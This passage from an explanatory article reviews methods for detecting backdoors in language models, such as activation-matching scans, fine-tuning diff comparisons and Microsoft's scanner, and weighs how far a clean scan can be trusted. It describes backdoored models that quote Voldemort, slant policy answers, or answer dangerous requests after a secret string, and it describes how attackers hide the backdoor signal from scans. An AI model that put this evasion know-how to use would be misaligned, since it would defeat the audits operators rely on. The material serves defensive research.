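A prompt that sets off the backdoor should get a high score. The method is useful because related prompts often do too. The auditor can send a broad collection of prompts, see which subjects score highest and use them to narrow the search for the trigger, without waiting for the suspect model to misbehave.

The paper's main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. A user who only mentions the books gets a normal answer. The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, and none of the prompts was the trigger itself. The Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, which points to the subject of the trigger, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored about three above, which points to the obsession.

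Another backdoor made the model give slanted policy answers only to users who said they worked for the federal government. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither reliably triggered the backdoor on its own.

The same paper tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by letting the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have triggered it. This suggests that a backdoor based on meaning may leak very little, although the test did not use the full scanner, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's study. The activation score ranked the question second among the 512 texts, between two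 meaningless strings of numbers, so the scan could help find useful leaks among many generated texts.

### How good is the ranking?

Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked related prompt groups much higher than chance would. The paper's ranking score is higher when related groups are closer to the top of the list, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the eight models, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

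An auditor cannot tell from the ranking alone whether a model is poisoned. Some group will come first even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups are suspicious, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that decision. The designers also included a few of the groups because they expected them to be close to a trigger. An auditor with no prompts about novels might have missed the Harry Potter backdoor.

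A trigger made of meaningless characters has no related subjects for the scan to find. Two of the tested models would answer any dangerous request that ended with a secret string. The scan could not recover the string, but it ranked requests about weapons and cyberattacks near the top, a sign that somebody had altered how the models handle them. That evidence is ambiguous, because independently trained models often refuse such requests in different ways.

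An auditor could reduce the risk of a shared backdoor by starting from a different family of models, but this makes the scan less sensitive. For two backdoors in Qwen models, the ranking score fell from around 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the comparison model came from the Llama family.

Other researchers have tried more direct ways to recover triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did, and they searched the model's internal directions for the condition that set it off. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can state its trigger.

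### Attackers who expect a scan

The activation-matching paper also tests an attacker who knows the method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of a clean model on prompts that resemble the trigger. This weakens the signal, but it also weakens the backdoor, which fires on fewer than half of the triggered prompts in every version.

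The paper takes this as evidence that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, which may be too optimistic. In one version, the backdoor still fired 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. Some attackers would accept that trade-off, although this version also misfired on 8% of similar prompts, which could reveal the backdoor. The test covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

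*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that look for a backdoor in the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. Each method produces ranked lists of words. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, for example, a good method should put "whale" near the top. The best method, which compares weights, put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

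No detection method worked against every attempt to hide a trigger. When the attacker trained the model to show no sign of the trigger on ordinary text, comparisons of activations and outputs largely failed, but comparisons of weights did not. Other changes to the weights largely defeated the weight comparisons but not the comparisons of activations and outputs. An auditor could run both kinds of comparison, but an attacker might also combine both kinds of evasion.

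Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but paired them with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, so it can find text that a model learned to recognize even when that text causes no harmful behavior. An auditor therefore still has to send a candidate trigger to the model and check how it responds. The experiments all used one model with 4 billion weights, and the team scored the lists of candidates by looking for a trigger word they already knew.

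### What a clean scan supports

How much a clean scan should reassure an operator depends on which backdoors they are worried about. Suppose that 1% of the models in a collection are poisoned, all with fixed triggers and fixed outputs, and that Microsoft's scanner detects 88% of them with no false alarms. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the poisoned models are instead triggered by a task, and the scanner misses all of those, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. An operator who worries only about task-based poisoning should get almost no reassurance from a clean result.

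Even the first of these figures holds only if the attacker trained the model much as Microsoft's team did, and only for models of similar size. The tests by Microsoft and by Sun and colleagues went up to 14 billion weights, and the activation-matching tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion. The largest open models are many times bigger, and none of the three studies shows whether the signals these scans rely on are stronger or weaker in them.

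Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside a different agent system. For instance, if the trigger is the name of a payment tool, a scan without tools is unlikely to find it. An operator who plans to connect a model to email or a company database should therefore include those tools and realistic documents in the test prompts, and repeat the scan after adding an adapter.
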